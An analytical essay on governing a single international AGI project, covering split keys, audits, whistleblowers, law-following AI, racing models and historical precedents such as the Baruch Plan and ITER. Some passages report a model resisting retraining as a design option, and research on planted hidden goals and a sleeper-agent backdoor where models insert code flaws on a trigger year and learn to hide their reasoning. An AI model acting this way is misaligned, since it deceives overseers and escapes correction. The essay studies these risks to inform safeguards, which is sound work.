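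The 0.3 per cent figure holds only if the founders fail independently. Suppose instead that a captured American government puts pressure on its eight allies, and each has an even chance of giving way. The chance that at least five do so is 93 in 256, or about 36 per cent. The overall chance that six shares end up in the wrong hands is then about 7 per cent, more than 20 times the original figure. If each ally has an 80 per cent chance of giving way, the overall chance rises to about 19 per cent, and the split key is hardly safer than letting the United States hold the whole key. Several of the allies depend on American military protection, so strong pressure is a realistic possibility. A flaw in the software that all nine used to store their shares would also link their failures.

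Split keys also protect the weights only while nobody is using them. The project has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controls the computers then may be able to keep a copy. The engineers who trained the model also had the weights before anyone encrypted them. The founders would therefore need their own inspectors both during training and whenever the model runs. The keys would be little help against an honest mistake, because nine governments that trusted the same misleading safety test would probably all approve.

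Kill switches apply while the model is running. Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding country access to switches for the project's data centres, in case the United States takes full control of the centres after creating AGI. This resembles the last row of the table, since the project can run only as long as all nine founders allow it. Any honest founder could stop a takeover, but there would be an 87 per cent chance that at least one switch was in bad hands. Forethought also suggests a milder version that Washington might accept, in which each founder owns some of the chips and can destroy only those. The allies could then slow the United States down by destroying their chips, but they could not stop it, because it would still have its own.

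In *Taking control* (2023), another early description of MAGIC, the laboratory itself would have a kill switch to halt AI development or withdraw a model in an emergency. That might stop a dangerous AI, but it would not protect anyone from the laboratory's leaders, because they would control the switch.

### Independent audit

Outside auditors could catch honest mistakes and deliberate tampering if they had enough access. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* describes an experiment in which researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked auditors to find it. The auditors found it only when they had the model's weights and training data. A team that could only query the model failed, and most outside auditors have no more access than that.

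The auditors' independence is just as important. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that the only American agencies able to test government AI for secret loyalties belong to the executive branch, which would benefit if the AI were loyal to the president. Companies that depend on the executive for contracts and export licences might infer what it wants. The foundation would therefore have a body that answers to Congress do the testing. In an international project, the auditors could answer to the members' parliaments.

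Cotra, who works for the evaluation group METR, has described on the blog Planned Obsolescence how auditing can fall short even when companies cooperate. Her team had to show in advance how each question related to misalignment, so it couldn't make broad requests such as "describe your training process in detail". A friend compared this to checking a building's security without blueprints by asking the owners if they knew of any unlocked doors. The companies could also redact what they had shared. For months, only a small group inside METR could discuss all the evidence, and when more people saw it, they raised many points that the group had missed. Publishing nearly all research, as under Plan A, would avoid many of these problems.

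Leaders who wanted to weaken an audit could narrow its scope, delay access or classify the results. An auditor's finding also changes nothing unless somebody can act on it. The auditors should therefore report to the board and the member governments at the same time, so that the director could not withhold a bad report.

### Protection for whistleblowers

Employees can reveal problems that auditors would not think to ask about. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a channel for dissent that must resolve complaints rather than just record them. She bases it on the process at the American nuclear regulator, where a panel of three, ideally with technical knowledge and from outside the complainant's chain of command, reviews the case. A representative can speak for the employee, who stays anonymous and may appeal. This would work well against incompetence, since an honest director would want to know what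 the staff feared.

If the people running the project act in bad faith, employees need a way to report concerns outside it. American law protects contractors who report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety", but an engineer who suspects misalignment may be unable to prove that the danger is specific. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests protecting anyone who reasonably believes that speaking out would make a catastrophe less likely. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* proposes letting national security whistleblowers go to Congress. An international project would need such rules in its treaty, because international organisations are usually immune from national courts and an employee might otherwise have nowhere to sue.

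Whistleblowing depends on an employee willing to risk a career and on someone outside the project with the power to respond. Leaders could weaken this safeguard by dividing the work so finely that nobody understands enough to complain, by hiring people loyal to them, or by giving the work to AI.

### Rules for the AI's behaviour

Leaders who replace their staff with AI remove people who might refuse an order. Forethought notes that several South Korean military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024, which probably prevented something worse. O'Keefe (2026), in *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, points out that soldiers and civil servants have their own values and can go to prison for breaking the law.

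One remedy is to publish rules for what the AI may do. The draft treaty for Intelsat for AGI would limit the model spec to prevent the AI from being loyal to any one country or person. *AI-enabled coups* recommends that developers forbid their AI to help with a coup or to insert secret loyalties into other systems. If the rules are public, anyone who uses the model can notice when it breaks them. Publication may also deter the people in charge from giving the AI bad rules, since they would have to do so openly or lie.

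*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes training AI to refuse unlawful orders. In sensitive settings such as government, AI agents would be loyal to the people they served only within the law. The idea comes partly from the law of agency, under which a human agent keeps a duty to obey the law, so that an employer cannot profit from harm by getting someone else to cause it (*The Law-Following AI Framework*, 2025). *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for governments to verify that AI agents will obey the law, even when told not to, before giving them official power.

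Law-following AI is aimed mainly at bad faith by the people in charge, and it would restore something like the soldier's ability to refuse orders. But it depends on the engineers who train the AI and the people who test it. In one experiment, researchers trained models to write normal code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, simple attempts to remove this behaviour only taught the models to hide their reasoning. A law-following model could contain a similar hidden exception.

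The law is also an incomplete guide. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) warns that AI might exploit unnoticed flaws in the law, and that legal ideas such as criminal intent do not apply easily to machines. A leader who controlled a legislature could change the law. An international project would also have to decide which country's law to apply, since an order might be legal in one member country and a crime in another.

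O'Keefe now accepts that law-following AI is not enough, because exploiting a loophole is legal by definition. He proposes that Congress forbid the use of advanced AI in areas such as criminal investigation and domestic military operations until it has approved the specific system, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. Congress would have its own experts, with separate staff for each party. He admits that Congress is unpopular and gridlocked, but a legislature can more realistically judge one system at a time than foresee every misuse. The parliaments of a joint project's members could also approve systems this way.

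A harder problem is that the people in charge could retrain the AI to obey them. Developers could try to make it resist retraining, but then nobody could correct it if it turned out to be misaligned. A safeguard against power concentration would have made loss of control more likely. A better solution is to leave the AI easy to correct but require several independent people to approve any change. The split key could help, because engineers cannot retrain a model whose weights they cannot decrypt.

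### The discretion that remains

In a project with all these safeguards, a dishonest director would have to deceive or win over the board, the auditors, several governments and much of the staff. That would be far harder than misleading a council that met four times a year. But somebody would still choose the board and the auditors, and somebody could amend the rules or declare an emergency that suspended them. The members could require a large majority for each of these decisions, but that would also make bad rules harder to fix.

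Many lawful choices would also remain, such as which research to do first, which countries should get a new technology, and whether to use the AI's advice against a rival. Hastings-Woodhouse keeps strategic decisions away from her board, partly so that it does not become too powerful. In an international project, the member governments would make these decisions, so the outcome would depend mostly on which of them had enough votes.

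The board would have to decide how much risk to accept and whether a safety case was good enough when test results conflicted. Experts disagree so widely about the danger that the board could honestly defend very different answers. The safeguards therefore reduce the need for trustworthy leaders more than the need for competent ones. Each independent check makes it harder for a dishonest leader to find accomplices. But the checks may not catch a leader's mistake, because the board, the auditors and the key holders may all share it, having read the same test results and learned from the same small group of experts. Governments could tolerate some doubt about any one official's honesty, but they would still need a board that could recognise a bad argument for safety and was willing to delay the project for years until it had a good one.

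## Whether one project is less likely to cause a catastrophe than several

Good boards and auditors would make a project safer, but some chance of a fatal mistake would remain, and the world would take that chance with each developer at the frontier. A reader of Forethought's note on a single western project thought the note largely missed this argument. The reader compared building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn that holds both aligned and misaligned systems. More projects mean more draws, and the reader thinks one misaligned system might be enough to cause a catastrophe, because destroying humanity is much easier than defending it.

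### How the risks add up

Suppose that each of *n* projects independently has a probability *p* of causing a catastrophe. The chance that none of them does is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For five projects at 5 per cent each, that is about 23 per cent. A single project with a 20 per cent risk would therefore be safer than the five together, even though it would be four times as dangerous as any one of them. These numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured the risk of a real project.

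Doubts about who will lead the project strengthen the case for having only one. Suppose that a project has an 80 per cent chance of careful leaders, who run a 2 per cent risk of catastrophe, and a 20 per cent chance of careless ones, who run a 50 per cent risk. One project has a risk of 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 50 = 11.6 per cent. For five projects with leaders drawn independently at the same odds, the risk is about 46 per cent, mostly because at least one of them has a 67 per cent chance of having careless leaders. A single project would need more than a 90 per cent chance of careless leaders to be as dangerous as the five. People who distrust whoever would run a single project therefore have a reason to want fewer projects, at least if they worry more about accidents than about concentrated power.

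The advantage disappears under other assumptions about the five projects:

| Assumption about the five projects | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Any failure is fatal, and failures are independent | 46.0% |
| Other projects contain half of all failures | 25.8% |
| Other projects contain four-fifths of all failures | 11.1% |
| All five fail together or not at all | 11.6% |
| Rivals' criticism cuts the risk under careless leaders from 50% to 4% | 11.4% |
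| *A single project, for comparison* | *11.6%* |

Several projects are safer than one only if containment works at least about four times in five. That might be realistic for today's AI, since other companies can help to stop a cyberattack by a rival's model. It is less realistic for a superintelligence, unless the other projects have equally strong systems that people can trust. Failures might also coincide, because developers use similar methods and a flaw in one model is probably present in the rest. In that case, five projects would be as dangerous as one. Criticism from rivals would have to be extraordinarily effective to make several projects safer by itself, though all these effects combined could do so more easily.

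One of the note's authors replied to the reader that a single good project might save the others. It could find and share a way to align AI, produce convincing evidence that ordinary training makes AI seek power, or show that safe methods can be profitable. If each of five projects has a 40 per cent chance of solving alignment, the chance that all of them do is only 1 per cent, but the chance that at least one does is 92 per cent. So having more projects can make the world much safer or much more dangerous, depending on whether one success is enough or every project must succeed.

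The reader doubted that companies would give such valuable secrets to competitors, and that most discoveries would change much unless a government imposed them. The author guessed that the best project matters more than the worst for the next few years, but that the worst might matter more once AI can design weapons capable of ending the world. This is plausible, and it makes a merger hard to time, because an early one would reduce the number of approaches people try and a late one would be harder to arrange.

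### *Racing to the Precipice*

The arithmetic so far treats each project's risk as fixed, but competition may increase it. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this effect, in which *n* teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the *enmity* between teams. When *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

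Suppose there are *n* teams and no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and each extra win is worth *es* more to it than a rival's win. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the 1/*n* of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when *es*/μ = 1/*n*, so every team chooses *s* = μ/(*en*), or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, each team chooses a safety level of one half when there are two teams and one fifth when there are five, so the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

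Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give these risks when enmity is at its maximum of 1. A higher μ means skill matters more, so a team gains less by skimping on safety.

| What teams know | Two teams, μ = 1 | Five teams, μ = 1 | Two teams, μ = 2 | Five teams, μ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 83% | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

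Knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous here. A team that knows it is weak takes risks to catch up, and a leader that sees a rival close behind is less careful because it could lose its lead. Adding teams usually raises the risk too, but it can lower the risk when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. With μ at 5 and enmity at one half, the risk is 3 per cent for two teams and 1.3 per cent for five. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

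In the model, a lone team wins however safe it is, so its expected payoff is *s*. It therefore chooses full safety, and its risk of disaster is zero. This does not show that a single project would be safe, because the model assumes that a team can have any level of safety it chooses. People who question whether those in charge would be competent are disputing that assumption.

One can add competence to the model by supposing that full precautions succeed only with probability *q*. The winner's AI then works with probability *qs*. Competing teams choose the same *s* as before, because *q* reduces the gain and the loss from cutting safety in the same proportion. When μ and *e* are both 1 and the teams have no information, two teams have a risk of 1 − *q*/2 and a lone team has a risk of 1 − *q*. The lone team is therefore safer than two equally competent teams. But a badly led lone team with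 a *q* of 0.4 would have a risk of 60 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for two fully competent rivals.

### Later racing models

In the 2013 model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory, which makes a close rival unusually dangerous. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* also lets luck affect who wins. States that learn about each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or close and compete harder. In this model, public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only if a small lead is nearly decisive.

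Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful result about rivals who can watch each other. In their model, two firms choose how fast to advance their AI, while safety research advances at a constant speed *g*, a fraction of the firms' top speed. A disaster can happen only while the leading firm's AI is ahead of safety research. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profits grow with its own capability, β the rate at which they shrink with its rival's, and λ the rate of disasters while AI is ahead, which is constant in the simplest case. If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain a safe pace. If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, they can, and an all-out race is no longer stable. Between these values, the firms may either keep a safe pace or race. A firm that expects its rival to race will race too, although both would be better off going slowly.

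So several profit-seeking developers might restrain themselves without merging, if the danger is great enough and they recognise it. Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder to sustain when firms can hide new models for longer before deploying them, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead. *Racing to the Precipice* had suggested that it was safer for developers not to know about each other's progress. The newer result seems more relevant to today's companies, which can respond to each other repeatedly and use models internally before releasing them.

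By contrast, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) finds that making a catastrophe worse does not slow the race if it would hit all competitors equally, because the harm then cancels out when each decides whether to wait. The two results probably differ because a firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model can lower its own risk by pausing while it is in the lead. A developer that believes someone else will cause the same disaster anyway has much less reason to wait.

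Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. The more firms compete, the larger the share they put into speed. When the number of firms passes a critical level, they keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. As Dziuda explains in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, a firm that dropped out would still suffer from any catastrophe, so it may as well try to win. Limiting the number of firms and giving the remaining ones more resources can therefore make the race safer. But the researchers also find that fewer projects are not always better, because adding a cautious public project may make private rivals more careful.

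People seem to react to rivals in roughly this way. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had more than 300 people play a racing game in pairs. In each round, a safe choice moved a player one step and an unsafe choice one and a half, but unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying. The researchers had predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60, but found no significant difference. In an unplanned analysis, players were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so and when they had fallen behind. This is modest support for the racing models, since players risked only their own winnings and could not cause a catastrophe for both.

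Competition can also improve safety. Forethought notes that companies may examine each other's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, or make safer products if customers want them and can tell the difference. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) describes a market in which competition leads firms to invest more in safety, although it also cuts the profits that pay for the investment. Competition works best on faults that customers notice, and customers may not learn that a model is misaligned until it is too late.

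### One rule for several developers

A shared limit on compute could also end a race, without a merger. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) models the period between AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Following an example from the AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, Gan assumes that this period would last 18 months with three companies racing, and that the risk of catastrophe would be 75 per cent. In the model, the risk is 53 per cent with two companies and 81 per cent with four or five. If one rule limited how much compute all three companies could use to make AI more capable, and the limit was set to maximise their joint profits, the period would last 69 months and the risk would be about 6 per cent. If only one company slowed to that pace, the risk would fall only to 57 per cent,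 because its rivals would slow down much less.

The companies race because each gains from arriving first but counts only its own share of the danger it creates. A lone company has no rival to beat and counts the whole danger, so Gan's formula gives it the same pace as the common rule. Most of the safety gained from a merger would therefore come from ending the race, and governments could achieve that by regulating several developers strictly. These figures assume that the total danger at a given pace does not grow with the number of companies. If each company instead added a fixed third of it, the risk under the formula would be about 4 per cent for a lone company and 6 per cent for three under the rule. This difference is tiny compared with the effect of ending the race.

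The reader who compared AGI to balls in an urn would also call such a rule centralisation, since one authority would decide who could train which models. Forethought uses the word only when a single project does all the *pre-training*, the first and longest stage of training a model. Forethought's definition is more useful here because a regulator that limits several companies does not own their AI.

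A lone project would go slowly only if its leaders were patient. Gan assumes that they accept another month of delay whenever it raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at least 0.25 per cent. Each of three racing companies in effect demands 8.3 per cent. The leaders of a single project might demand more than 0.25 too, because they feared a foreign rival or wanted to finish before an election. The same formula shows what would happen:

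| Gain in safety that leaders demand for a month's delay | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| 0.75% | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| 2.75% | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| 8.3% | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

A monopoly whose leaders were in enough of a hurry would be as dangerous as the race it replaced. To match the safest row of the table, they would have to keep more than 99.9 per cent of their compute away from capability research for nearly six years, while customers, ministers and their own engineers asked them to go faster. If they could delay by at most a year, they could not get the risk below 47 per cent.

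Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not a forecast. If the risk in the race starts at 25 per cent, the common rule lowers it to about 4 per cent, so the benefit is smaller if AI is less dangerous. The model also assumes that safety research keeps producing useful knowledge, which might not be true of an incompetent project. It does give some support to Plan A's research transparency, because companies that published every advance immediately would have no lead to race for and would slow to the same pace. However, the model leaves out foreign companies, which could also use the published research.

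### Rivalry with China and theft

A western project would face at least one rival that it could not absorb. Forethought suggests that pooling all western compute might still reduce the pressure to race, because if it sped up American work, the United States would have a longer lead over China and could use more of that lead to pause. But China might respond by centralising its own development, perhaps more efficiently, or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan. Teams inside the western project could also compete with each other. Forethought's best guess is that centralising would not much reduce the risk of an AI takeover, because the race with China would probably intensify and governments could regulate several western companies fairly well. That argument is much weaker against a project that includes China, or one protected by a ban that China obeys.

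Theft could also create new projects. A single project would have fewer security systems that could fail, and probably more money and government help for security. But Forethought expects it to attract earlier and more serious attacks, and if it grew large enough, it might have more staff and buildings to protect than the separate companies combined. A government could also require strong security from each separate company. Forethought thinks a single project might do more to stop weaker thieves than to stop China, which has the skill to attack a well-defended target and would be more eager to attack a single project.

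The reader who made the urn argument replied with invented numbers. If a thief has a 50 per cent chance of stealing from a single project, but only a 33 per cent chance with each of three because the effort is divided, the chance of at least one theft from the three is 70 per cent. This assumes that the attempts are independent and that all three projects have models equally worth stealing. The main point holds without those assumptions, because companies differ in how much they spend on security and a thief can choose the most careless one near the frontier.

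Another reader objected to comparing the two arrangements on the same date. If pooling compute brings dangerous models sooner, the single project has less time to prepare its defences. It would therefore be fairer to compare how secure each arrangement is when it reaches a given level of capability. By that standard, a single project that hurried could lose much of its advantage.

### Whether centralising speeds up or slows down progress

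It is uncertain whether a single project would progress faster than several. MacAskill's plan would pay for larger training runs, which should speed up progress. Forethought expects pooled compute to help but thinks bureaucracy and a loss of innovation could cancel the gain. One reader of the note thought centralising would probably slow progress massively and called this the most important consideration. Another said the pace depends on thousands of small decisions, so two teams with the same compute may progress at very different speeds.

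The Manhattan Project started when there was almost no western effort to centralise, so the readers argued about nuclear fusion instead. One said that many groups were working on fusion in the 1960s and learning quickly, but that the field then centralised and progress became very slow. Another replied that fusion had needed better magnets and materials, so centralisation was more likely a result of the difficulty than its cause. The first answered that supporters of the tokamak, a reactor that holds hot gas in a ring-shaped magnetic field, had won most of the funding for half a century and left better designs undiscovered. Nobody can check this without knowing whether such designs exist. AI also differs from fusion because its main method already works, so a project might advance for years just by using more compute, without a new idea.

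A slow project may not reduce the risk from misaligned AI, because a bureaucracy that delays capability research could delay safety research just as much. The project would then build advanced AI later without understanding it any better. A slowdown is most useful when the project's leaders choose it and move people and compute to safety work, which takes competence and patience that a badly run project would lack.

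## What earlier international and secret projects show

People disagree about whether a project's leaders or its rules would matter more, and there is no international AI project to study. But governments have tried to put a dangerous technology under common ownership, built a weapon in secret, and run shared laboratories for decades. Economists have also measured what happens to countries when their leaders die suddenly.

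### The 1946 plans for atomic energy

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US State Department set up a committee to study how to put atomic energy under international control. Dean Acheson, a senior department official, chaired it with David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power agency. Their advisers, led by the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, concluded that inspection would not be enough, because inspectors who did no atomic research would soon know less than the people they were inspecting. They proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations, which would own the world's uranium mines and do all the dangerous work itself, including research on weapons. Countries could run safer facilities, such as power stations, under licence.

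The authority would have been a monopoly like MAGIC, but its designers thought harder about what would happen if it collapsed. They wanted to spread its plants among many countries, so that no government would gain a great advantage by seizing the ones in its territory. That safeguard did not depend on the character of the authority's director. It would work less well for AI. A country that seized a uranium plant would still have needed time to build bombs, but one that seized a data centre holding the model weights could use the model at once.

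The plan also relied on a doubtful technology. Oppenheimer hoped engineers could "denature" nuclear fuel by adding material that made it useless for bombs but still good for power stations. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a history of these plans written for its lessons about AI, reports that other scientists criticised the idea soon after the plan became public, and that it never worked out. Limits on compute could similarly fail as better algorithms reduce the compute needed to build powerful AI.

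President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch opened his speech in June 1946 by announcing "a choice between the quick and the dead". Williams (2005) calls the speech revolutionary in its aims and accurate in its fears. Baruch had refused to be a "messenger boy" for the Acheson-Lilienthal report, and he changed its plan. Private companies would keep the mines, violators would face swift punishment, and no country could use its Security Council veto to avoid it. A survey of Soviet uranium would come first, while the Americans would keep their bombs until a later stage. The Soviet Union would therefore have given away secrets first, and the United States could have pulled out with little loss.

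The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. Every country would destroy its atomic bombs within three months of the treaty taking effect, punish violators under its own laws and keep its veto. Only the United States had atomic bombs at the time. When the UN's atomic commission voted on Baruch's plan in December, ten members supported it and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which was widely understood as a veto. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

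Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that any of several causes might have been enough. The two governments had conflicting interests around the world, and the discovery of Soviet atomic spies in February 1946 had turned American opinion against cooperation. By the middle of the year both sides were negotiating mostly for propaganda, and both built bombs throughout the talks. Baruch put much of his effort into removing the veto. Some of his American critics thought the veto didn't matter, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could respond as they liked, including by going to war, whatever the voting rules were.

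Individuals did influence the details. Baruch's vanity made the plan harsher, and the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, began to champion international control shortly before he retired, when he had little to lose. But a more tactful negotiator would still have had to persuade Stalin to admit foreign inspectors and Congress to give up the bomb. The episode therefore gives reason to doubt that able and well-meaning people can get an agreement from governments that do not want one. Los Alamos National Laboratory similarly says that the original report depended on American and Soviet cooperation from the start. The episode does not show how the authority's director would have behaved, since the authority never existed.

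The Baruch Plan shows that governments can come to support very ambitious plans quickly. Within a year of Hiroshima, the only country with atomic bombs had officially proposed to eventually hand them over. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that such support can be shallow or cynical. In September 1945, about 70 per cent of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90 per cent expected other countries to build one soon. The scientists who had campaigned for international control were unprepared when Truman chose Baruch to present the plan, and had no effective reply. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that technical experts need political allies as well as good proposals.

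Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) suggests that a monopoly on a dangerous technology may be far less feasible than partial, targeted enforcement, like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency after 1957. ControlAI's *Cold War to Code War* emphasises that countries resist giving up sovereignty even when doing so would be good for humanity. Both readings are reasonable, but the partial measures came late. The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 nuclear weapons by 1959. If an intelligence explosion took a year, partial measures that arrived a decade after the first dangerous AI would be too late to help.

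An agreement on AI might be harder to reach than one on atomic weapons. Private companies lead the field, AI is already worth a great deal of money, and its development is harder to detect than a bomb test. There is also no known point at which better AI stops being useful, whereas a country that can already destroy any attacker gains little from more bombs. But today's great powers know much more about each other than the Americans and Soviets did in 1946, and are less completely opposed. Zaidi and Dafoe, who make these comparisons, add that the atomic talks are a single case and that one large shock might have changed their outcome.

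### The Manhattan Project

President Roosevelt approved the American atomic programme in October 1941, and its scientists tested a bomb in July 1945. At its peak the project took about 0.4 per cent of the country's annual output. The scientists who had pressed for it, many of them refugees, believed they were racing Hitler. But in June 1942, before the Americans had achieved their first chain reaction, the German government decided against a full-scale bomb programme, partly because it could not finish in time to affect the war. When Allied intelligence officers established late in 1944 that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left the project, but almost everyone else stayed, and they tested the bomb two months after Germany surrendered.

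Fear of losing a race to Germany started the Manhattan Project, but the project continued after that fear had gone. By then it had factories and staff, its leaders had ambitions for it, and the bomb could be used against Japan. In the late 1950s American intelligence also overestimated a rival, predicting that the Soviet Union would have hundreds of long-range missiles by about 1961. In 1961 the Americans could find only four, and had about forty themselves. Both cases support Hastings-Woodhouse's proposal for a separate team to track rivals, but an AI project would also need a commitment to slow down if its rival turned out to be far behind.

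American officials made the opposite mistake about the Soviet bomb. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the Manhattan Project, usually said after the war that the Soviet Union would need 20 years to build one, but it took four. Two senior science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had warned in September 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years, but the project's secrecy rules kept them from arguing this openly. Groves was confident partly because he thought the United States and its allies could buy up nearly all the world's good uranium. He kept that effort secret, so few people could tell him it would not work.

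Zaidi and Dafoe describe how Groves used his control of information to gain political power. He won arguments by pointing out how little his opponents knew, and he questioned the loyalty of several who disagreed with him. Even the armed forces lacked basic facts. A January 1946 war plan called for 196 atomic bombs, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year. Truman was visibly shocked in 1947 to learn how few bombs the country had.

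Groves was extremely good at getting a bomb built, and his success gave him authority over questions on which he was badly wrong. A better choice of director might not have prevented this, because a government that wanted a bomb would probably have picked someone like him. Letting a second group see the same evidence and report separately to the president would have been more useful. His case supports stronger limits on directors, particularly on their control of information.

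The project's record on judging catastrophic risks is mixed. Before the first test, its physicists correctly calculated that an atomic explosion could not set fire to the atmosphere. In 1954 the same laboratory tested a hydrogen bomb that it expected to yield about 6 megatons. The bomb yielded 15, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would hardly react. The fallout injured people on islands and a fishing boat outside the danger zone. Some of the world's most capable physicists made this mistake, so an AI project with excellent staff could also approve a safety case with one false assumption in it.

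Allies who join an American-led AI project might learn from Britain's experience with the atomic bomb. Britain began its own bomb programme first, then sent its scientists to join the American one as a junior partner. In the Quebec Agreement of 1943, Roosevelt and Churchill promised that neither country would use the bomb against anyone without the other's consent, which gave Britain a formal veto. Britain consented in July 1945 with little debate, since it depended on the United States for much else. The following year, Congress passed a law that ended most sharing of atomic information, even with Britain. Truman ignored another secret wartime promise of cooperation, which he had not known about when he took office. The allies in MacAskill's proposal would need their rights written into a ratified treaty, because one president's promise may not bind the next president or Congress.

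The people who built the bomb had very little say in its use. Seventy scientists signed a July 1945 petition by the physicist Leo Szilard, which asked President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had been told the terms of surrender and had refused them. The petition did not reach Truman in time. Truman did not have to approve each attack separately. An order of 25 July directed the air force to drop the first bomb and then further ones as soon as they were ready, which covered the attack on Nagasaki. After that attack, Truman ordered that no more be dropped without his express permission.

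An AI project could make the same mistake by approving a model for deployment in general and letting its staff decide on each later use. The members would do better to decide, before the model exists, who must approve which uses. The comparison with AI is limited because a bomb cannot copy itself or mislead its makers, and because a single government ran the bomb project during a world war. A peacetime project run by several governments would have more people who could object, provided they were told what was happening.

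### CERN and ITER

CERN's members have equal votes but pay according to their national income, which gives the largest payers more power than their votes alone would. In June 1994, 17 of the 19 members were ready to approve the Large Hadron Collider. Germany and Britain held up the decision because they wanted the host countries, France and Switzerland, to pay more. The council approved the collider that December, after the hosts agreed. This suggests that a country paying half the cost of an AI project might often get its way even without half the votes.

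The collider started later and cost more than planned, but not disastrously so. The members had approved about 2.6 billion Swiss francs for the accelerator and expected it to start in 2005. A review in 2001 put the overrun at about 480 million francs, or 18 per cent. The first beam circulated in September 2008. Nine days later, a faulty electrical connection caused a helium leak that damaged dozens of magnets, and repairs took more than a year.

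ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in southern France, has done much worse. The European Union, the United States, China, Russia, India, Japan and South Korea signed its treaty in 2006. The EU pays about 45 per cent of the construction cost and the others about 9 per cent each. They expected construction to cost about €5 billion and the machine to start in 2016. The cost has grown to roughly €25 billion. Under the project's 2024 schedule, research will begin in 2034, 18 years late, and the reactor will run on its full fusion fuel in 2039.

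Most of the extra trouble comes from how the members share the work. Each member wanted its own industry to learn to build fusion reactors, so the members contribute mainly parts instead of money. European and Korean companies, for example, make different sections of the same steel vessel, and engineers in France have to fit them together. Each member also has its own agency, which answers to that member's government and not to ITER's director.

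An outside review of ITER in 2013 criticized both its leadership and its structure, and recommended replacing the director. Bernard Bigot took over in 2015 after asking for and getting more authority over the national agencies and a reserve fund for unexpected problems. Construction went faster for several years, but he could not change the treaty. By 2022, inspectors had found defects in the vessel and its cooling pipes that needed long repairs. A better director helped, but mostly after the members had given him more power.

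That complicates the case for stronger limits. ITER's director had too little authority over ordinary engineering, where quick decisions do little harm and delay is expensive. Nobody there had to decide whether to release something that might be impossible to recall. An AI project could give its director wide powers over hiring, buying and building, but very little power over training or deploying a more dangerous model. It could avoid much of ITER's trouble by asking members for cash and hiring one contractor, as MacAskill suggests, although it would then depend more on that contractor.

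Both organisations have also faced a member or partner turning hostile. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN decided to end its cooperation with Russia, which was never a full member, and did so in late 2024. ITER kept Russia in, partly because it supplies parts the reactor needs. ITER's example is encouraging for those who hope the United States and China could work together through a crisis, but its members have much less to fear from each other's access to an unfinished reactor than they would from a hostile member inside an AI laboratory.

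Before its collider started, CERN had to judge a warning from a few critics that the machine might create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. A group of physicists, mostly CERN staff, answered in 2008 that cosmic rays had been hitting the Earth for billions of years, causing more energetic collisions than the collider would, without harm. Opponents sued in Hawaii, where the judge ruled that the court had no jurisdiction. The European Court of Human Rights refused to issue an emergency order.

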